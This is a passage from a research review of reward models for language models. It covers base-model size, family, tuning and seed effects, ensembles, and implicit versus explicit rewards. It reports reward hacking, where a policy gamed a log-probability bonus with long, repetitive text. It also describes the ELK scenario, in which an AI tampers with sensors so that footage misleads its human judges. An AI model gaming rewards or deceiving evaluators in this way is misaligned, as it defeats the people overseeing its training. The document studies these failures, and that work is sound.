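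*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) gives direct evidence that probable text can be bad text. In one experiment, a policy was rewarded for passing an automatic check that it had followed its instructions, plus a bonus based on the response's average log-probability per token under a reference model. That average rose from −1.50 to −0.68, while rated quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91. Responses grew from 485 tokens to 1,677 and became very repetitive. Li and colleagues' reward adds up log-probabilities instead of averaging them, so this experiment doesn't quite test it. Multiplying the average log-probability by the average length gives a total of about −730 before training and −1,140 after, so a summed reward would have penalized the padding. But it can also favor a curt answer over a useful one, because every added token lowers the total.

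Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model could reward itself for false or harmful statements that match its training text, and suggest occasional correction by people or rules. A more cautious version of their claim is that a base model contains information about quality that a reward model can learn to use from labels. In *Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025), a classifier trained on the internal representations of general language models learned to tell good reasoning from bad. Because the classifier needed labels to do this, the result supports the argument that labels select concepts the base model already has more than the claim that the base model contains a ready-made reward.

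### "Good" and "looks good to the labeler"

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors. The AI predicts what the camera will show after each possible plan, and people judge whether the predicted footage looks good. Some plans replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The footage then looks fine, even though the AI must have represented the tampering to predict that footage.

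To extract that knowledge, the developers train a "reporter" that answers questions using the predictor's internal state. They train it on easy cases, where people can tell what happened, and hope that it also answers hard ones truthfully. Two kinds of reporter would fit this training data perfectly. The "direct translator" converts what the predictor represents into human terms. The "human simulator" works out what a person would believe after seeing the footage. Their answers differ only in cases where the footage would mislead a person.

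The same problem arises with an ordinary preference pair. Suppose the prompt asks for a program that finds the median of a list. One response sorts the list and returns the middle value, and the other returns the mean. A competent labeler prefers the first, which is correct and looks correct. Later the reward model has to score two long programs. One is clumsy but works, and the other is tidy but silently returns a plausible number when a calculation fails. A reward model that learned "is correct" would score the clumsy program higher, while one that learned "looks correct to the labeler" would score the tidy program higher.

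Ten thousand more pairs like median against mean wouldn't settle which of the two concepts the reward model has learned, because both predict every label. Labelers' mistakes can favor "looks correct" over "is correct". Suppose each concept puts a reward gap of 2 between the responses in a pair. When a labeler prefers a tidy but broken program, that label has a probability of 0.88 under "looks correct" and 0.12 under "is correct". Each such label favors "looks correct" by a factor of 7.4, and five of them favor it by about 22,000 to 1, however many thousands of correct labels the data also contains. A random slip, where the labeler clicks the wrong button on an easy pair, counts equally against both concepts. This is why Wentworth's window depends on the type of noise. Random errors do little harm, but errors that the base model can predict favor a concept that tracks the labeler's judgment.

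A reward model can learn a mixture of the two concepts. Suppose the representation has one axis for being correct and another for looking correct, and the median pair differs by 1 on each. The max-margin head is then (0.5, 0.5), which weights both equally, and it gives the two long programs the same score if their qualities are exactly opposite. If the base model represents looking correct twice as strongly, the difference becomes (1, 2) and the head becomes (0.2, 0.4). The tidy, broken program at (−1, 2) now scores 0.6, and the clumsy, working one at (1, −2) scores −0.6. If the base model instead represents being correct twice as strongly, the ranking reverses. In this simple picture, the ranking depends on how strongly the base model represents each concept, which the labels don't control.

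The labels may also select a concept other than correctness or a careful labeler's opinion. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) reports that reward models for reasoning tasks rely on whether a solution is complete and logically structured, without verifying that its steps lead to the answer.

### Replies to the objection

One remedy is to get labels from someone who knows more than the reader. A programmer who deliberately hides a bug knows which program is broken, even if nobody else can tell, and such labels count against the concept "looks correct to an ordinary reader". Christiano, Cotra and Xu consider a version of this and answer that a reward model could instead learn what an extremely thorough human would conclude, and would then fail only on flaws that no human would recognize. They also consider AI assistants that help people understand more. Their counterexample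 is that a model may acquire some knowledge through training far more efficiently than any assistant could explain it.

For most requests to a chatbot, a reward model that scored responses by "what an extremely thorough human would conclude" would already be a large improvement. The remaining gap between that conclusion and the truth matters when responses go beyond what experts can check. Checking the answer automatically, where possible, can sometimes avoid the problem.

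Another reply, based on the selection argument, is that training may find the true concept more easily. Christiano, Cotra and Xu agree that this is plausible at first sight, since the predictor already represents what is going on. But they deliberately use a strict standard, under which a training method fails if they can describe any coherent case that defeats it, however unlikely. They have therefore shown only that labels don't guarantee the right concept, which leaves open how often real training finds the wrong one. There is some reason to worry about language models, because ordinary text is full of people's reactions to what they read, including mistaken ones, and predicting it requires a good model of those reactions.

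Designing training to favor a direct translator over a human simulator is also hard. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state, as a direct translator's should. The counterexample is a human simulator that uses the internal state as a source of random numbers, so its answers vary but all fit what a person could see.

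### Predictions an experiment could check

If labels mainly select concepts the base model already has, a better base model should give a better reward model from the same preference data, and a network of the same size without pretraining should do much worse. A few labels should be enough to train a useful reward model, and a head trained on one subject should work on others where the same concept applies. Random label errors should do less damage than the same number of errors that follow a pattern.

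Riskier predictions follow from the claim that the pretrained model already contains a usable reward. A model that has only been pretrained should rank responses about as well as a trained reward model, even when the two responses in each pair are equally long and use equally common wording. Further preference labels should add little. Training a policy to produce responses with high probability under the pretrained model should also improve those responses, as judged by people who don't know how the policy was trained.

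Testing the underdetermination objection requires pairs in which the worse response looks better to labelers, and an independent way of knowing which response is worse. The base model must also be able to detect the flaw, since otherwise an error would show only that the model lacked the relevant knowledge. If reward models score the worse response higher on such pairs, and training on more easy labels doesn't reduce these errors, the objection describes a real failure. If they usually score the better response higher, even after training only on easy or unreliable labels, the results support Millidge's optimism, at least for flaws of the kind tested.

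## Experiments that change the base model and keep the preference data

Researchers have tested how much the base model matters by training different base models on the same preference pairs. The base models differed in size, family, amount of tuning after pretraining, or only in the random seed used for pretraining.

None of the experiments below includes a randomly initialized network of the same size, so they can show that the choice of pretrained model matters, but not how accurate a reward model would be without pretraining.

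### Size

Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 of their Reddit comparisons. Each doubling of the comparisons raised validation accuracy by about 1.1 points, and each doubling of the model's size raised it by about 1.8. At those rates, doubling the model's size raises accuracy about as much as tripling the number of comparisons.

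The larger model's advantage carried over to news articles. Trained only on Reddit comparisons, a reward model with 1.3 billion parameters agreed with labelers on news summaries 62.4% of the time. One with 6.7 billion agreed 66.5% of the time, close to the 66.9% agreement between labelers. The gain was about 1.7 points per doubling of model size, nearly the same as on Reddit posts. The larger model was also more sensitive to meaning. It scored the original summary above a version with the participants' roles reversed 97.2% of the time, compared with 92.9% for the smaller model.

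Using a larger network in this experiment changes both capacity and what the network has learned from pretraining. Capacity alone is the less likely explanation, because even the smallest network had about 2,500 weights per comparison, more than enough to memorize the labels.

Model size helped much less when Stiennon and colleagues ranked summaries by their log-probability under the supervised models. Larger supervised models didn't reliably agree better with labelers. On pairs of summaries from policies trained with human feedback, this ranking did no better than chance, while the reward models still got 62% right. The larger models evidently contained more information about quality, but labels were needed to extract it. This counts against the claim that a usable reward exists before any labels are collected.

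*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) makes a broader comparison, with models of up to 52 billion parameters. On each set of pairs, the researchers trained a reward model with a scalar head and, separately, an imitation model, which continued next-token training on the preferred responses and ranked new ones by average log-probability per token. On three datasets where quality is a matter of degree, including the Reddit summaries, the scalar head was much more accurate and often gained more from size. On six datasets where answers are either right or wrong, the two methods did about equally well. The researchers suggest that imitation did well on code because the language models had already trained on a lot of Python. Next-token probability may therefore be a decent guide to correctness where most of the training text is correct, but not to finer differences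 in quality.

Newer experiments have also found that larger models are more accurate, by varying amounts. For *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) built reward models on T5, an older Google language model, with 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. Accuracy on the Reddit comparisons rose from 65.8% to 69.3% to 71.4%, or about 1.5 points per doubling in size. On comparisons between an assistant's replies, it rose only from 66.7% with the smallest model to 69.2% with the largest.

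Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, introduced a harder test and trained 120 reward models to study it. In five of its six subjects, a reward model must pick the one good response out of four, so guessing gets 25%. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters raised the average score from 72.8 to 76.1 for reward models built on Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct, and from 68.2 to 72.2 for those built on another tuned version of Llama. Each doubling in size added only a little over one point on average. Skywork's public 8-billion-parameter reward model, also based on Llama 3.1, scores 84.1, so differences in data and training recipe can outweigh a ninefold difference in size.

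### Family

Developers tend to build reward models on whatever base model is popular. In December 2024, about half of the top 30 entries on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, were built on Llama 3 models. The original RewardBench has 2,985 preference pairs in four categories: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning.

To find out how much this habit hurts reward models, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, 2025) trained reward models from 40 chat models with 0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters, using the same small preference dataset for all of them. They searched for the best learning rate for each model separately and kept the checkpoint that did best on validation data, so that no model family had an advantage because a shared setting happened to suit it.

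They divided the models into three size groups and compared the best model in each group with that group's Llama 3 model. The best model scored 3% to 14% higher on RewardBench. These are relative gains, so 14% on a score of 70 would be about 10 points. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Google's Gemma 2 consistently scored higher than Llama, both with the Bradley-Terry loss and with a method that predicts separate ratings for qualities such as correctness and coherence. However, the smallest group ranges from half a billion to three billion parameters, so size may account for some of the gains there.

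It is harder to establish why one family is better than another. Ahrabian and colleagues compared the RewardBench scores with results on 33 other benchmarks and found correlations of 0.8 or more for many of them. The strongest was with ANLI, a test of whether one statement follows from another. Still, choosing base models by a single benchmark missed many of the best ones. A regression picked the top models more reliably using five features: two coding tests, a test of detecting toxic language, a test of following instructions, and the number of parameters.

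Adding estimates of each model's pretraining data reduced the regression's average error from 3.2 points to 1.7. The estimates were based on the probability each model assigned to documents from sources such as GitHub and Wikipedia. A model can assign such documents a high probability because it trained on them or because it predicts text well in general. The regression was fit to at most 40 models, so some of the improvement may also be noise.

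Mathematical skill is a more specific example of an inherited ability. In Malik and colleagues' experiments, a reward model built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct got 71.6% of the math questions right, against 61.7% for one built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and trained on the same data. The Qwen-based model also scored slightly higher than the 70-billion-parameter Llama one, which got 69.9%, but that difference is only about three of the 183 questions. Qwen's Instruct models are themselves strong at math, which fits this pattern.

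But the best family depends on the preference data, so there may be no single ranking of base models for reward modeling. Malik and colleagues used two collections of preference pairs. With only the larger one, the Llama-based reward model averaged 69.4 and the Qwen-based one 63.7. With both, the Qwen-based model was slightly ahead, 73.3 to 72.8.

Reward models also ranked text by their own base model, or by a close relative of it, a little higher than other reward models did. Malik and colleagues found this with responses from eight language models to 977 prompts, and it held when they separated the reward models by training data. A benchmark whose responses all came from one family could therefore favor reward models from that family. (Families differ in their values as well as their abilities, which a later section covers.)

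### Tuning after pretraining

Models from different families differ in architecture, pretraining text and later tuning. Comparing versions of a single pretrained model removes the first two differences. Two studies, one by Ahrabian and colleagues and one by Malik and colleagues, did this with Llama 3.1 8B. They built reward models on Meta's version that was only pretrained, Meta's Instruct version, and three stages of Tulu 3, a tuned version whose developers published the intermediate models. These stages are supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and finally reinforcement learning on answers a program can check.

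| Base model | RewardBench overall | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | RewardBench 2 overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained only | 72.9 | 53.7 | 64.7 | 79.1 | 64.9 |
| Tulu 3, supervised fine-tuning | 84.2 | 70.8 | 84.9 | 85.8 | 68.2 |
| Tulu 3, after DPO | 81.6 | 69.1 | 82.3 | 80.1 | 68.7 |
| Tulu 3, after reinforcement learning | 80.2 | 65.6 | 83.5 | 78.5 | 68.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 83.2 | 68.2 | 84.6 | 84.7 | 72.8 |

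After training on the small preference dataset, the pretrained-only model scored 72.9% on RewardBench, where guessing gets 50%. It got 93.9% of the ordinary chat pairs right, almost as many as the tuned models, but barely beat guessing on hard chat. Supervised fine-tuning added about 11 points overall, mostly in hard chat and safety.

That gain has at least two possible explanations. Fine-tuning on conversations may change the hidden representation so that good and bad replies are easier to tell apart, which would let the reward model learn more from the same labels. Or the fine-tuning data may supply information about what people want that the pretrained model lacked. For instance, examples of when to refuse a request would directly help a model on safety pairs. These experiments can't separate the two explanations. In either case, part of what a reward model takes from an instruction-tuned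 base comes from examples that people chose to teach good behavior, not from next-token pretraining on ordinary text.

More preference data doesn't remove the advantage. Malik and colleagues trained on about 350,000 pairs, and the Instruct version still led the pretrained-only one by 7.9 points for Llama and 5.1 for Qwen. About half of each lead came from one subject, Ties, which asks questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. To do well, a reward model must score every right answer above every wrong one, by more than the spread among the right answers. Without Ties, the average leads shrink to 5.1 points for Llama and 2.7 for Qwen. Much of the benefit of instruction tuning here was therefore in how evenly the reward models scored equally good answers, which ordinary pairwise accuracy doesn't measure.

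The two studies disagree about the later training stages of Tulu 3. Ahrabian and colleagues found that reward models scored 4 points lower when built on the model after DPO and reinforcement learning, and suggest that these stages slightly damage other abilities. On RewardBench 2 the scores hardly changed, although the safety score fell from 89.8 to about 86. The larger preference dataset may have offset the damage, or the decline may be specific to the first benchmark. Ahrabian and colleagues call for more research because they had few models to compare. Both studies found a benefit from supervised fine-tuning, so that result is better supported.

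The base model that gives a reward model a higher benchmark score isn't always the better choice for training a policy. Malik and colleagues trained two reward models on the same preferences, with the same learning rate, for one pass. The one built on Llama Instruct scored 69.4 on RewardBench 2, and the one built on the supervised Tulu model scored 60.0. The Llama-based model was also slightly better at choosing the best of 16 responses. But when they trained the supervised Tulu model with PPO, its average on nine tasks rose from 54.1 to only 56.4 with the Llama-based reward model, and to 59.5 with the Tulu-based one. With the combined preference data the difference was larger, with averages of 54.5 for the Llama-based reward model and 60.4 for the Tulu-based one.

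Malik and colleagues conclude that the reward model and the policy should come from the same lineage. Both lineages here start from the same pretrained Llama, so the mismatch must come from later tuning. A weaker KL penalty didn't close the gap. However, every policy started from Tulu, so we can't tell whether a shared lineage matters in general or whether rewards from Llama Instruct simply work badly with PPO in this setup. Telling these apart would require training Llama Instruct with both kinds of reward model.

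### Pretraining on cheap comparisons

Developers can also deliberately prepare a base model for preference labels. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* proposes an extra stage, preference model pretraining, between ordinary pretraining and training on human labels. In this stage the model trains on millions of comparisons taken from Stack Exchange answers, Reddit comments, and Wikipedia edits that reverted suspected vandalism. It then trains on a much smaller set of comparisons for the target task.

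The extra stage reduced the number of labels the models needed, even when the public comparisons were very different from the final task. For example, comparisons of Stack Exchange answers helped models judge summaries. With only 500 final pairs, the stage clearly improved models with more than about a billion parameters but didn't appear to help smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, the large models still benefited, but less. These results fit the prediction that a good representation matters most when labels are scarce. They are weaker evidence about pretraining on plain text, because the extra stage supplies judgments of quality.

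The form of the public comparisons also mattered. Suppose text A is better than text B. In the ranked form, the model learns to score A above B. In the binary form, it learns from two separate comparisons to score A labeled "good" above A labeled "bad", and B labeled "bad" above B labeled "good". The binary form gave reward models that were about 5 points more accurate after 500 final pairs and 2 points more after 5,000. The researchers had expected the ranked form to work better, since it matches what a reward model does later.

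They suggest that a model trained on rankings has to unlearn them when the new task ranks text differently, and an experiment with synthetic data supported this. The binary form of the loss helps explain why. Both sides of a comparison contain the same text, so adding any amount to that text's score doesn't change the loss. The model has to learn which features make a text good or bad, but it doesn't have to learn an overall ranking of texts. Training on the final labels can then use those features without first reversing an earlier preference. This is close to the idea that labels select among concepts a model already has.

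In another version, the researchers replaced the worse text in each Reddit pair with text written by a language model. This needs no further human judgments, and it worked even better on a test of choosing sensible continuations and somewhat better on summaries. The reason may be that both tests contain machine-written text. As in Pukdee and colleagues' analysis, such training rewards anything more common in human writing than in the model's.

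### Changing only the pretraining seed

Size, family and tuning all change what a base model can do. Eisenstein and colleagues made a much narrower change, varying only the random seed. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five T5 models from scratch with the same architecture, method and text collection. The seed set the initial weights and determined which documents each model trained on, because no run got through the whole collection.

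Eisenstein and colleagues then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times on the same labels, with a different seed each time. This gave 25 reward models for each task and size. Two of the tasks used preference pairs, one for Reddit summaries and the other for an assistant's replies. In the third, the models judged whether a summary was consistent with its source. To make scores from different reward models comparable, the researchers added a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair toward zero.

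The 25 reward models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out pairs, with a standard deviation below one point on both preference tasks at every size. But equally accurate models can make different mistakes. For example, two models that are each right 71% of the time, with independent errors, would agree on only 59% of pairs. When the 3-billion-parameter models compared two new summaries from the supervised policy, they agreed 86% of the time if they had the same pretraining and 78% if they didn't. The pretraining seed therefore affected which summaries the models scored higher even before anyone had optimized a response.

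The disagreement grew with more candidates. Given 64 summaries of the same post, reward models with the same pretraining chose the same one 43% of the time, compared with 26% for those with different pretraining and 1.6% for random choice. In reinforcement learning, agreement fell as training went on, especially with a weak KL penalty and between reward models with different pretraining.

Another measurement indicates how much of an apparent improvement depends on the particular reward model. A random summary scored 0.67 on average. The best of 64 averaged 2.88 from the reward model used to select it, 2.63 from others with the same pretraining, and 2.35 from those with different pretraining. About 11% of the apparent gain disappeared under a new fine-tuning seed and 24% under a new pretraining seed, so most of it remained in both cases. Some loss is inevitable, since selection favors responses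 that the reward model overrates. The extra loss between pretraining runs means that some of this overrating came from the base model. This extra loss was about as large with smaller base models, so increasing their size didn't solve the problem.

### Ensembles and the errors they share

If reward models make different mistakes, averaging their scores should cancel some of those mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles of five reward models, made either from five fine-tuning runs on one pretrained model or from five separate pretraining runs. The table gives win rates for choosing the best of 64 Reddit summaries, where a win means the chosen summary scored higher than a sample from the supervised policy.

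| Size of each reward model | One reward model | Five fine-tunings, same pretraining | Five separate pretrainings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |

At every model size, varying the pretraining helped more than varying only the fine-tuning. But making a single model larger helped even more. One 3-billion-parameter reward model did slightly better than five separately pretrained 770-million-parameter models, even though the five have more parameters in total.

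A larger T5 reward model, rather than people, scored these summaries. It was trained on the same preference data as the smaller models and may share some of their errors. As a check, Eisenstein and colleagues asked PaLM 2, a general-purpose Google language model that hadn't trained on these preferences, to compare responses. For summaries, it also favored the ensembles whose members were pretrained separately. For the assistant's replies, the two kinds of ensemble didn't differ significantly in best-of-n, although both beat single reward models.

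Ensembles made more difference in reinforcement learning, which moves the policy further. For the assistant task, policies were trained against 220-million-parameter reward models and scored by the larger T5 model. Reducing the KL penalty coefficient from 0.1 to 0.025 lowered the score from 1.43 to −0.35 with a single reward model, from 1.50 to 0.04 with an ensemble that shared its pretraining, and only from 1.51 to 1.22 with an ensemble whose members were pretrained separately. Diverse base models can therefore postpone overoptimization, though PaLM 2's evaluations showed more of it than the T5 model's scores did.

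Averaging can't remove an error that every member makes. Eisenstein and colleagues found several in policies trained on ensembles with separate pretrainings:

- For the assistant task, about half of the replies came to contain lists. Only about 8% of the replies in the preference data did, whether labelers had preferred or rejected them.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied passages about twice as long from the post. The labelers' preferred summaries were only slightly longer than the rejected ones.
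- Policies rewarded for factual consistency wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers in them, which leaves less to get wrong.

The lists are the hardest case to explain, because they were equally common in preferred and rejected replies. No simple correlation in the labels would lead the reward models to score them highly. The pretrained models may have represented lists as similar to some other quality that labelers liked, such as being well organized. If so, five pretraining runs on the same kind of text would tend to share the error. But lists became that common with only three of the five individual reward models, so the seed mattered here too. The policy's own tendency to write lists may also have contributed. Since all the runs used the same architecture, text collection and preference pairs, the experiment can't identify the source.

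Eisenstein and colleagues give a more general reason why reward models in an ensemble share errors. The models tend to disagree about borderline cases but agree too readily about responses far from their training data, where they all extrapolate in the same way. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that they are right about an unusual response. An ensemble of models from different families, or with different pretraining text, might do better, but Eisenstein and colleagues didn't test one.

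### Is the representation responsible?

The T5 experiment shows that pretraining seeds affect later scores, but it doesn't test whether the hidden representation is the reason. Yang and Park (2026) tested this directly in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, using a small artificial setting unrelated to preferences.

Yang and Park trained 278 small transformers on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. Each city appeared only as a code, so a model could learn the map only from the statements. The runs differed only in their initial weights and the order of the data. Yang and Park then fine-tuned every model to calculate the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all outside them. The test mixed cities from the two groups.

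All the runs had final pretraining losses within 5% of one another, but their accuracy on mixed questions ranged from 7% to 50%. Only 15 of the 278 runs reached 30%. The median run got 89% on new questions of the familiar kind, so an ordinary held-out test wouldn't have identified the runs that did well on mixed questions. Changing the fine-tuning seed usually mattered much less than changing the pretraining seed.

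Next they changed the representations themselves. Supplying each city's true coordinates inside the network raised accuracy on mixed questions from 17% to 90%, while supplying shuffled coordinates left it at 17%. They also trained two poor runs to match a good run's hidden representations, first on ordinary pretraining text and then during fine-tuning, which raised accuracy to 28% and 27%. When they trained the poor runs to match the good run's next-token probabilities instead, the outputs became more like the good run's, but accuracy stayed at about 7%. Two models can predict text in nearly the same way and still learn different things from the same examples.

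In fine-tuning of the whole network, the runs that did well on mixed questions changed their weights less than the others. Models with poor representations fitted the familiar questions by reshaping those representations, which didn't help on mixed questions. When Yang and Park restricted how far the representations could move, these models could no longer fit even the familiar questions well. If the same holds for reward models, good accuracy on familiar pairs can hide a poor starting representation.

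We should not expect real reward models to differ this much. The networks in this experiment were tiny, and the test required them to connect two regions in a way that no fine-tuning example did. The T5 reward models disagreed about many responses, but those results showed no sign of a sevenfold difference in quality. Yang and Park also repeated the copying experiment with Pythia, a family of small language models that its developers pretrained several times with different seeds. In a model with 160 million parameters, copying the representation of a stronger run raised accuracy on unfamiliar two-step questions from 25.6% to 40.3%. In a model with 410 million parameters, copying helped in 22 of 24 tests on the deeper layers. Copying the early layers did not help at either size.

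## Experiments that change how the score is read from the base model

Developers can get a reward from a language model by adding a scalar head, by using the probability that the model gives to the response, or by asking the model whether the response is good and using the probability of its answer. Even when these methods start from the same base model and train on the same labels, they don't score new responses equally well.

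### Scoring a response by its own probability

A language model that developers have trained with direct preference optimization (DPO) can itself serve as a reward model. Its implicit reward for a response is

r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

where π is the trained model, π_ref is usually the same model before training, and β is a positive constant. A response scores high if training has made it more probable. The loss is again the Bradley-Terry loss, so an implicit reward model differs from an explicit one only in how the score comes out of the network.

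Razin and colleagues worked out how one ranked pair changes the implicit reward of a new response, again with frozen hidden representations. For an explicit reward model, the change depends on a single inner product, as the theory section explained. For an implicit one, it is a sum over every combination of a token in the new response and a token in a ranked one. Each term is the inner product of the representations from which the model predicts the two tokens, multiplied by a coefficient:

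ρ = (1 if the tokens match, otherwise 0) − p₁ − p₂ + q

Here p₁ is the model's probability for the new response's token at the ranked token's position, and p₂ is its probability for the ranked token at the new token's position. The overlap q is the inner product of the model's next-token probabilities at the two positions. Terms from the chosen response are positive, and terms from the rejected response are negative.

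The coefficient ρ is positive when the tokens match. When they differ, it is likely to be negative if each would fit well in the other's place, as synonyms do. Suppose a model completing "My answer is" gives "yes" and "sure" a probability of 0.4 each, "no" 0.1 and "never" 0.05. A labeler prefers "yes" to "no". For the new answer "sure", ρ is −0.47 with the chosen word and −0.17 with the rejected one, a net effect of −0.30. The score of "sure" falls, although it means the same as the word the labeler chose. The score of "never" falls by the same amount, so the comparison doesn't change which of "sure" and "never" ranks higher.

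This happens because next-token probabilities must add up to one, so making "yes" more probable takes probability from every other word, whatever it means. Razin and colleagues prove more generally that, with frozen representations and one-token responses, an implicit reward model gives equal scores to any two responses missing from its training data, however long it trains and however good the representations are. Real implicit reward models can rank longer responses because these share many words with the training data, but the ranking depends partly on the specific words used.

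### New wording and new subjects

Razin and colleagues first tested this with prompts that ask whether a model agrees with a statement. They wrote four agreeing answers, marked as preferred, and four disagreeing ones. After training on 80 prompts, explicit and implicit reward models both ranked these answers perfectly, even for new prompts. The researchers then replaced the answers with paraphrases such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope". The explicit reward models still got 100% right, but the implicit ones got about 2%.

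An accuracy of 2% is far worse than guessing, and the choice of words may explain why. Both agreeing paraphrases begin with "My", as do two of the four rejected training answers and none of the preferred ones. An implicit reward model that had made "My" less probable as an opening would score the agreeing paraphrases low. The experiment shows how badly word cues can mislead an implicit reward model, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

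A more realistic experiment used 2,000 pairs from the chat dataset UltraFeedback and six instruction-tuned base models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Training changed all the weights, and both kinds of reward model fitted more than 99% of the training pairs. The table gives their average accuracy on other pairs.

| Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| New chat pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
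| Chat, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| Chat, in French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| Chat, in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| Math, from RewardBench | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| Math, from RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| Code, from RewardBench | 75.4% | 83.0% |

The explicit reward models did better on all the chat tests, but paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of both kinds by about the same amount, 6.5 and 6.7 points. Translation into French reduced the explicit models' accuracy more than the implicit models'. If implicit reward models relied only on matching words, they should have been close to guessing in French. Razin and colleagues point out that new chat pairs also use new wording, which would explain why the gap was already there before any paraphrasing. The drop in French also suggests a limit to how closely a base model's representation of a translation matches that of the original.

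Training on 1,000 math pairs from RewardMATH produced a much larger gap between the two kinds of reward model. Both got 97% of new RewardMATH pairs right, but on the RewardBench math pairs the explicit ones scored 98.8% and the implicit ones 51.5%. The explicit reward models trained on chat had scored 51.3% on these pairs. The base models evidently represented some difference between good and bad solutions that training on chat hadn't taught the reward models to use. That difference may be correctness, but because small models reached such high accuracy after so few examples, it could also be a difference in style that the two math collections share.

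Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared explicit and implicit reward models more broadly in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They used three instruction-tuned base models with 2 or 7 billion parameters. They trained on each of three preference datasets, then tested on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on five other datasets. The explicit reward model beat the implicit one in 52% of comparisons on the dataset used for training, and in more than 90% on the others. On those other datasets, the implicit reward models lost 3% in accuracy on average and 7% at most.

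The other datasets differed in both prompts and responses, so Lin and colleagues also tested each kind of shift separately with the 2-billion-parameter model. For prompt shift, they trained on Reddit summaries and tested on summaries of news articles. For response shift, they kept the UltraFeedback prompts but took new responses from two versions of Llama 3 8B and had GPT-4 choose the better response. The explicit reward model was more accurate under both shifts.

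The explicit reward model was also better than the implicit one at labeling responses for further training. Lin and colleagues started with a DPO-trained policy that won 10.1% of comparisons with GPT-4 after an adjustment for length. They ran two more rounds of DPO, using a reward model to label the policy's new responses. The win rate rose to 13.9% with the explicit reward model and 11.1% with the implicit one.

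On familiar data, Lin and colleagues found no difference between explicit and implicit reward models, while Razin and colleagues found a gap of more than 10 points in chat. The gap may arise because Razin and colleagues trained on far fewer pairs than such datasets usually contain, and a small dataset covers fewer of the words in new responses. The studies also disagree about new prompts, but they tested different changes. Moving from Reddit posts to news articles keeps the task the same, while moving from chat to math or code changes it. The evidence that explicit reward models do better is therefore strongest when the task stays the same and the wording or source changes. Razin and colleagues leave open why implicit models sometimes do better on a new task.

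### The rival explanation

Other researchers had suggested that implicit reward models do worse because their task is harder. Raising the reward of a correct response means making it more probable, so an implicit reward model seemingly has to learn to recognize correct responses and also to write them, which is often harder.

Razin and colleagues show that the argument fails. They multiply the reference model's probability of every correct response by e^(δ/β), then rescale all the probabilities so that they sum to one. In the resulting model, every correct response has an implicit reward exactly δ higher than every incorrect one, so the model always ranks correct responses above incorrect ones. But its chance of writing a correct response is at most e^(δ/β) times the reference model's. If δ/β is 5, that factor is about 148, so if the reference model succeeds once in a billion attempts, the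 new model still succeeds less than once in six million.

This proves that such a model exists, but not that training will produce one. Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network of points that visit each point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard, in general, to find. They trained reward models from Pythia-1B on 1,000 networks of ten points, each with a valid route as the preferred response and an invalid one as the rejected response. On new networks, the implicit reward models got 99.3% of the pairs right and the explicit ones 98.0%. But when asked to write a route for each network, the implicit models produced no valid ones, even for the training networks.

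They also tested two smaller differences between explicit and implicit reward models on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. An explicit reward model usually reads only the last token's representation, while an implicit one uses the representations at every position. Only the implicit one subtracts the reference model's log-probability. The pattern stayed the same when they averaged the explicit model's representations over the whole response and removed the reference from the implicit one.

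### Freezing the base model or training it

Experimenters also choose how much of the base model to change. Training only the head keeps the pretrained representation intact, but the head can use only what is already easy to read from it. Training the rest of the network too can add what is missing, but it risks damaging what was already there.

The danger comes partly from the random initial head. For each pair, the gradient pushes the preferred response's representation along the head's weight vector w and the rejected one's in the opposite direction. Because w starts out random, the network first moves its representations along an arbitrary direction. These changes can fit the training pairs without making sense for other responses. Kumar and colleagues described the effect in 2022, with theory and experiments on image classifiers.

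In *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) looked for the same effect in reward models. They trained an instruction-tuned Gemma model with 2 billion parameters on different amounts of Unified-Feedback, a large collection of preference pairs. One version had a frozen base and a small nonlinear head. The ordinary fine-tuned version used a linear head and LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the network's weights. A third version used the extra loss explained below. The two unfamiliar tests were HHH-Alignment, which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and MT-Bench, which contains human preferences between chatbot replies.

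| Training pairs | Method | New Unified-Feedback pairs | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Frozen base | 62.2% | 68.8% | 67.6% |
| 8,000 | Fine-tuned | 66.1% | 65.1% | 67.7% |
| 8,000 | Fine-tuned with extra loss | 69.0% | 71.9% | 69.8% |
| 40,000 | Frozen base | 63.9% | 68.6% | 68.2% |
| 40,000 | Fine-tuned | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| 40,000 | Fine-tuned with extra loss | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% |
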